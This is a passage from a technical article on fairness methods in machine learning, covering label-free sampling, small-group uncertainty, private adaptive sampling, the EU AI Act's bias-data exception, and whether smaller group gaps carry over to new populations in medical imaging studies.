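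It is also vulnerable to wrong class labels, because a mislabelled example looks like a mistake by the first model and so enters the minority set. If 1% of the roughly 9,900 retraining images had the wrong hair-colour label, about 99 images would be mislabelled, which is more than the number of blond men. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for label errors that developers can add to last-layer retraining.

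### Training without group labels

Developers often have no group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) lists cost, privacy and fairness concerns among the reasons. FIS, a sampler introduced in *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), needs group labels only for a small validation set. That set must also have true labels and come from the same population as the test data.

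For each candidate $z$ in a large unlabelled pool, FIS guesses a label and estimates how a training step on that candidate would change a fairness loss $\phi$ on the validation examples $v$:

$$\text{influence on fairness}\approx-\eta\sum_{v}\nabla\ell(z)^\top\nabla\phi(v).$$

This is the same product of gradients that FORML uses to set its weights. A negative value predicts a smaller disparity. FIS computes a similar figure for accuracy, drops candidates predicted to worsen accuracy or fairness, and obtains true labels for those with the best predicted effect on fairness. It rejects an update if validation accuracy falls below a threshold.

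FIS does not require collecting everyone's group label, but its choice of training data depends on a few people in the validation set. If that set contains ten older women, FIS uses only their ten gradients to estimate which training examples would help older women. FIS also trailed ordinary training in NH-Fair, so there is little reason to rely on it yet.

Another option is to use the model's own predictions as labels. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, started with a network that classified gender correctly for 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women in a test set of mostly East Asian faces. They used it to predict the gender of people in FairFace, a racially balanced set of photographs, and then trained it further on its confident predictions. With "pseudo-balancing", they used equal numbers of predicted men and predicted women.

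| Further training on FairFace | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| Guessed labels, unbalanced | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Guessed labels, balanced | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| True labels | 95.4% | 79.7% |

Balancing the guessed labels cut the gap from 49.3 to 5.1 points, and women gained more than men lost. Using the true labels left a wider gap of 15.7 points but gave better results for both men and women.

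Pseudo-balancing can also add wrong labels to the training data. In one test, the unlabelled photographs showed only East Asian women, so every guess of "man" was wrong, and balancing would make half the training labels wrong. Accuracy for women was 44.1% with balancing and 74.6% without. With a different rule for accepting guesses, balancing helped on the same photographs, but overall accuracy was still slightly below the original network's.

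Using an existing model to predict someone's group has similar risks. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports that training directly on groups predicted by CLIP does not guarantee fairness. Its method uses CLIP only to estimate how often the recorded groups are wrong, then allows for that error rate during training.

### Groups too small to measure

Even with perfect labels, a sampler may not be able to tell which group is worst off once attributes are combined. If the 100 positive women in the running example fall into five age bands, each band has 20 women on average. Suppose the model misses 6 of the 20 in one band, a miss rate of 30%. The Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

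$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p=0.3$, $n=20$ and $z=1.96$. This works out as $0.332\pm0.187$, or from about 15% to 52%. The band could be doing much better or much worse than the women's average of 30%. With 100 women and the same miss rate, the interval would run from 22% to 40%, and narrowing it to about five points either way would take more than 300.

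A sampler that always picks the worst group makes the problem worse, because it selects extreme values. If ten groups of 20 people each have a true miss rate of 20%, the chance that at least one group has an observed miss rate of 35% or more is about 60%. The sampler would then favour that group because of chance, and redrawing the same 20 people would not correct the estimate.

Merging small groups gives steadier estimates but can hide the people who are worst served. The choice of groups also affects whether balancing works. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares ways of dividing the same data and finds that resampling and Group DRO improve worst-group accuracy with some divisions but reduce it and widen the gap with others.

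### Why extra draws cost privacy

A trained network can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that a change to one person's record barely affects the result. If datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, a private training program $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(M(D)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in O)+\delta$$

for every set of possible results $O$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the change can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

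The usual method for private training, DP-SGD, shortens any gradient above a set length (clipping) and adds random noise to each update. Random batches add protection, because a step reveals nothing about people outside its batch. Adaptive sampling reduces this protection for the group it favours. In the running example, a woman with a positive label has a 20% chance of entering an ordinary batch of 200, but an 80% chance at FairBatch's upper limit.

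Reweighting would leave everyone's chance of being selected at 20%, but it conflicts with clipping. If a woman's loss counts four times as much, her gradient is four times as long, and clipping may cut it back to its original length.

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, adjust the clipping along with the sampling. Their method, ASC, gives each group $g$ a weight $\lambda_g$ that grows with its loss, much as Group DRO does. In a batch of $M$ people, it draws $\lambda_gM$ from that group and sets the group's clipping length to keep the privacy loss of the step within a fixed limit. ASC clips gradients to a shorter length in groups it samples more often. It also adds noise to the group losses before using them to update the weights.

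The guarantee adds up these costs. Over $T$ steps, with new group weights every $k$ steps, the total is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=T\,\varepsilon_{\text{step}}+\left\lfloor\frac Tk\right\rfloor\varepsilon_{\text{loss}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the cost of measuring the group losses once. These costs are in Rényi differential privacy, a version that is easier to add up over many steps, and the researchers convert the total back to the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

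The guarantee protects a person's features and label but not their group membership, because it compares datasets in which one member of a group replaces another member of the same group. It offers no assurance to someone who mainly wants to keep their ethnicity or religion secret.

The table gives test results at $\varepsilon=1$, with worst-group accuracy first and then the average of the groups' accuracies.

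| Task | DP-SGD | Private reweighting | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with few eights | 20.4%, 84.8% | 62.8%, 74.7% | 75.2%, 86.3% |
| Gender of celebrities, grouped by gender and hair colour | 16.7%, 67.8% | 28.3%, 72.5% | 64.4%, 75.9% |
| Bank fraud, grouped by age and true label | 0.9%, 50.0% | 44.9%, 56.2% | 46.3%, 57.8% |

ASC had a large lead on the two image tasks. On bank fraud, its lead over reweighting was smaller than the variation between runs, and it still misclassified more than half of the worst group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues write that ASC does not sacrifice overall accuracy, but their average gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. DP-SGD labelled almost every application as honest, so if fraud is rare, it would be right about most applications and could have the highest accuracy per person.

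Sampling a very small group more often cannot fully make up for its size. Over a long training run, doubling the group's sampling rate roughly halves the gradient length allowed under the privacy guarantee, so the group's maximum contribution to an update stays about the same and depends on how many members it has.

### What EU law allows

As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Providers can use this exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why they are needed, and delete them once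 the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission, with conditions, to other AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so developers should check the current text before relying on either version.

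## Whether smaller gaps carry over to new populations

Developers often train a network on one set of people and then use it on a different set, such as people from another country or a later decade, or people scanned on another machine. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. It can reopen a gap between groups even if the network has not overfitted and treats unseen people from the original source fairly.

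### When the link between group and label changes

An adaptive sampler adjusts each group's share of the batch to close the gap between groups on the available data. The gap may not stay small in a population with a different combination of groups, labels and features.

Suppose a developer trains a model for demographic parity on the running example. The model finds 90% of positive women and 70% of positive men. It also wrongly marks 30% of negative women as positive, but no negative men. That makes 210 positive predictions in each group of 500, so the gap is zero.

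The developer then uses the model in a new city, where 40% of women and 40% of men are truly positive. People with the same gender and label have the same distribution of features in both places, so the model's error rates for each combination of gender and label do not change. The table compares this model with the uncorrected one, which finds 70% of positive women and 90% of positive men and makes no false positives.

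| | Training population | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, women and men | 20%, 60% | 40%, 40% |
| Marked positive by the corrected model | 42%, 42% | 54%, 28% |
| Gap, corrected model | 0 points | 26 points |
| Marked positive by the original model | 14%, 54% | 28%, 36% |
| Gap, original model | 40 points | 8 points |

In the new city, the corrected model has a larger gap than the model nobody corrected. If a model marks a share $t_a$ of the positives and $f_a$ of the negatives in group $a$ as positive, a change of $\Delta p_a$ in the group's base rate changes its rate of positive predictions by

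$$(t_a-f_a)\,\Delta p_a.$$

For women this is $0.6\times0.2$, a rise of 12 points, and for men it is $0.7\times(-0.2)$, a fall of 14 points. The model still compensates for a difference in base rates that does not exist in the new city. FairBatch's objective for demographic parity with unequal cells contains that difference as a constant, $c$, which is 0.4 in the training data and would be 0 in the new city.

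The corrected model's gap in equal opportunity is 20 points in both places, because that measure covers only people with a positive label. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, a gap in equalised odds carries over unchanged if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both places among people with the same group and label. For demographic parity, the condition is that the inputs have the same distribution within each group as a whole. The new city meets the first condition but not the second, because a larger share of its women have a positive label.

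### Correlation shift

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, measure the link between group and label with the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(Y{=}1,A{=}1)\Pr(Y{=}0,A{=}0)-\Pr(Y{=}1,A{=}0)\Pr(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}{\sqrt{\Pr(Y{=}1)\Pr(Y{=}0)\Pr(A{=}1)\Pr(A{=}0)}}.$$

With $A=1$ for men, $\rho$ is about 0.41 in the running example and 0 in the new city. A correlation shift is any difference in $\rho$ between two datasets. If the overall shares of positives and of men stay the same, $\rho$ is proportional to the difference in base rates between the groups.

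They build on a theorem by Menon and Williamson to show that a higher correlation forces a worse trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. In the running example, there are 200 more positive men than positive women, so any model with equal rates must make at least 200 errors per 1,000 people. In the new city, a perfect model already has equal rates.

The limit does not apply to equalised odds alone, since a perfect model satisfies it at any correlation. But if a model keeps its gaps in both demographic parity and equalised odds to at most $\varepsilon$, then

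$$|p_1-p_0|\;|t-f|\le 2\varepsilon,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the base rates and $t$ and $f$ are one group's true and false positive rates. With base rates 40 points apart, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, at least one of the gaps must be 16 points or more. With base rates 20 points apart, the minimum is 8.

These results describe the best that any model can do on a single dataset. They do not determine how much worse a particular model performs when it is applied to a different dataset. Roh and colleagues study that question through simulation and experiments.

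Their remedy is a resampling step before training:

1. Collect the group and true label, but no features, of a small sample of people from the new population, and estimate the difference in base rates.
2. Find shares for the four cells that have this difference and are otherwise as close as possible to the shares in the training data. The overall proportions of positives and of each group may move only slightly.
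3. Draw a new training set with those shares from the old examples.
4. Train on it with FairBatch or another fairness method.

If the base rates in the new population differed by 20 points instead of 40, and the overall proportions stayed fixed, the new training set would be 15% positive women, 35% negative women, 25% positive men and 25% negative men. If the base rates were equal, the shares would be 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%, the same as in Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. Reweighing therefore prepares a model for a population with equal base rates, even if the population it is used on has unequal ones.

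The table shows accuracy and then the gap, in points, for logistic regressions meant to achieve demographic parity. The gap is again each group's distance from the overall rate. In the first three rows, the base rates differed half as much in the test data as in the training data. In the last row, the researchers trained on incomes from the 1990s and tested on incomes from the 2010s.

| Data | FairBatch alone | Reweighing, then FairBatch | Resampling step, then FairBatch |
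|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82.1%, 4.8 | 85.9%, 5.5 | 83.6%, 0.3 |
| COMPAS | 64.7%, 3.8 | 65.3%, 9.4 | 64.8%, 2.7 |
| AdultCensus | 82.5%, 1.7 | 81.8%, 2.0 | 82.4%, 0.8 |
| Incomes, 1990s to 2010s | 64.3%, 12.8 | not reported | 69.4%, 6.8 |

FairBatch alone kept much of its benefit in the first three tests, where ordinary training had gaps of 17.3, 12.9 and 7.4 points. Reweighing before FairBatch gave a larger gap than FairBatch alone in all three. Under a larger shift, when the difference in base rates on the synthetic data fell to a tenth of its training value, FairBatch's gap rose to 10.8 points, and the resampling step cut it to 0.3.

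The income test is the most realistic, because the features had changed as well. FairBatch's gap was 12.8 points, compared with 4.4 for a FairBatch model trained on data from the 2010s. Roh and colleagues give no result for ordinary training in this test, so it is unclear whether FairBatch improved on it.

In the first three tests, the program also received the exact difference in base rates. In the income test, it estimated the difference from 1,000 people and got 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. This is more accurate than the theory guarantees, since about 880 people from each group are needed to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability. All of them need true labels, which can be hard to get. A bank that starts lending in a new city has to wait to see who repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

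### Skin photographs and intensive-care records

Populations can differ in more than their mix of groups and labels. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on 12,024 cases from a US service that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. They counted a prediction as correct if the network's three highest-ranked conditions included the true one. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

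The researchers found that every part of the data they tested had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. The rates of some conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed. Among women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had five pictures instead of three. Resampling by age and diagnosis could correct for the first two changes but not for the change in the photographs.

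Their second test used patients from a single Boston hospital. They trained a network on 80% of 17,641 patients from general intensive-care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on other patients from those units and on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were less accurate than for others in the general units and more accurate in the cardiac units. A sampler that favoured this age group because of its results in the general units would have helped a group that was already ahead in the cardiac units.

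Schrouff and colleagues then corrected the age gap by adjusting the finished network's predictions.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalised-odds gap | not stated | almost 0 | 5 points | 16 points |

The correction nearly eliminated the gap where the researchers had tuned it and more than tripled the equalised-odds gap elsewhere. It was applied after training, so this result does not test resampling. Still, a sampler with shares tuned to the general units would have the same problem, because the tuning data would not include the cardiac patients either.

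### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did include resampling. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together) and six training methods:

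- ordinary training;
- fixed resampling;
- Group DRO;
- two adversarial methods, which train the network so that a second network cannot tell a patient's group from its internal features; and
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

Group DRO adapts its weights during training, but none of the six adapts its sampling.

On new X-rays from Boston, several methods narrowed the gap in missed diagnoses with little loss in overall performance, and fixed resampling did so in some cases. The researchers then checked whether the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race. In the second case, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

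Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere were negatively correlated in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and the correlation was positive but below 0.5 in another three. In the other eight, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well. Overall diagnostic performance was much more predictable, with a high correlation in every case.

The gap in a new place can be split into two parts:

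$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{old}}+(\Delta_1-\Delta_2),$$

where $G$ is group 1's error rate minus group 2's, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in their error rates caused by the move. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that they trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays. Its gap between women and men there was only 0.1 points. In Boston, the share of sick patients it wrongly called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A sampler in California could have worked only on the first 0.1.

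Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, a developer would have obtained smaller gaps on average by choosing networks whose internal features revealed the least about a patient's group than by choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six methods, one of the adversarial ones did best.

Jones and Glocker give a theoretical reason why removing group information might help only when a network is used on a new population. With unlimited data, an ordinary network keeps group information only if it helps predict the label. If new patients resemble the training patients, removing it can therefore only make predictions worse. Removing it can help when the link between group and label was specific to the training hospital.

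No algorithm can tell from the training data alone whether a smaller gap will carry over to a new population. If a disease appears less common in one group, the group may be healthier, or its members may have less access to a doctor who could diagnose them. The same records fit both explanations, but the two explanations lead to different predictions for a new hospital. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for reducing bias depends on assumptions about the cause of the bias, and that no single method suits every place.

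### Heart scans

Heart scans provide the most direct test of whether changing the make-up of batches helps patients elsewhere. The networks in these studies outline the heart's chambers and muscle. Researchers compare each outline with an expert's using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, expressed as a percentage. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

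In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) used scans of 5,903 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 80% were white. With ordinary training, the average score was 93.5 for white people, 88.9 for Asian people and 85.9 for Black people. Scores did not differ significantly between women and men, who were about equally common in the data. In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) varied these proportions and again found significant bias by race but not by sex.

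The 2021 study then filled every batch with equal numbers from six racial groups. Scores rose to 93.7 for Asian people and 93.1 for Black people, and the standard deviation across the six groups fell from 3.25 to 1.22. The published averages imply that the score for white people dropped to 90.9, the lowest of the six. The program could not respond to this drop because the shares were fixed. An adaptive sampler would probably have started sampling more white people again before their score fell so far.

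Discarding data narrowed the spread further, to 0.65, but lowered scores much more. With only 87 people from each group, every group scored about 80.

All of these tests used UK Biobank scans. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, added an outside test on 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London. They deliberately made the training data imbalanced, with 4,221 white people and 15 Black people. Oversampling then gave both groups equal shares of each batch, so the program drew each Black person's scans about 280 times as often as each white person's.

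Cropping was a different kind of remedy. Earlier work by the same team had traced much of the bias to parts of the image outside the heart. With cropping, one network finds the heart, the program removes everything around it, and a second network draws the final outline. The table lists the median score for white people, the median score for Black people, and the gap between them.

| Method | UK Biobank | St Thomas' |
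|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6, 84.6, gap 5.0 | 88.6, 87.9, gap 0.7 |
| Oversampling | 89.4, 89.1, gap 0.3 | 88.5, 87.2, gap 1.2 |
| Reweighing | 89.1, 83.1, gap 5.9 | not reported |
| Group DRO | 89.3, 86.5, gap 2.8 | not reported |
| Cropping | 95.9, 93.7, gap 2.1 | 91.7, 90.3, gap 1.4 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 95.8, 94.1, gap 1.6 | 92.8, 92.0, gap 0.8 |

On UK Biobank, oversampling almost closed the gap and lowered the score for white people by 0.2 points. The score for the 223 Black people in the test set rose by 4.5 points, despite the risk that the network would memorise the 15 people that oversampling repeated so often.

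Reweighing did not help, although it gave each group the same total influence as oversampling did. The noise that An and colleagues describe is a more likely explanation than Lee and colleagues' suggestion that reweighing gave too little influence to white people, whose hearts may vary more, because oversampling reduces their influence by the same amount. If both groups' gradients are equally large, An and colleagues' formula gives an average squared gradient about 71 times as large with weighting as with sampling, because most batches contain no Black people and a few contain one with a very large weight. Group DRO is harder to compare because it used a different loss function from the other methods.

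At St Thomas', oversampling did not reproduce its success. The gap was slightly larger with it, and both groups scored slightly lower. This is weak evidence against the method because there was hardly any gap to close. With 30 white and 54 Black patients, the spread of the scores implies a random error of about 0.7 points in each gap, and neither gap was statistically significant.

The outside test may also have been easier. It used only images of the heart when full, while the UK Biobank test included images of the contracted heart. In the 2021 study, the gap between white and Black people under ordinary training was 5.4 points on images of the full heart and 9.8 on images of the contracted heart.

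Cropping had a clearer benefit outside UK Biobank. Combined with oversampling, it left the gap at St Thomas' about the same as with ordinary training, but raised scores by more than 4 points for both groups. Oversampling also helped both groups once the images were cropped. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to using a remedy that addresses the cause of the bias. The result fits that explanation, though it comes from one hospital.

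### From stored data to daily use

All of these experiments used stored records and images, so they cannot show how a rebalanced model affects people in practice, where staff may correct its output. Puyol-Antón and colleagues note that clinicians typically edit automatic heart outlines by hand, which removes some of the bias but takes time and introduces new errors. A gap in the network's scores could then lead to extra work on some patients' scans instead of worse results.

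Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require an outside test of clinical AI and relied on the maker's own assessment. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, running the model on current patients without letting it influence their care, and monitoring it after release.

A single hospital may have too few patients for such a check to detect anything but a large gap. With the 84 patients at St Thomas', a gap in heart-scan scores would have to reach about 1.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The check could therefore detect the 5-point gap seen in UK Biobank, but not whether oversampling had narrowed or widened a 0.7-point gap.
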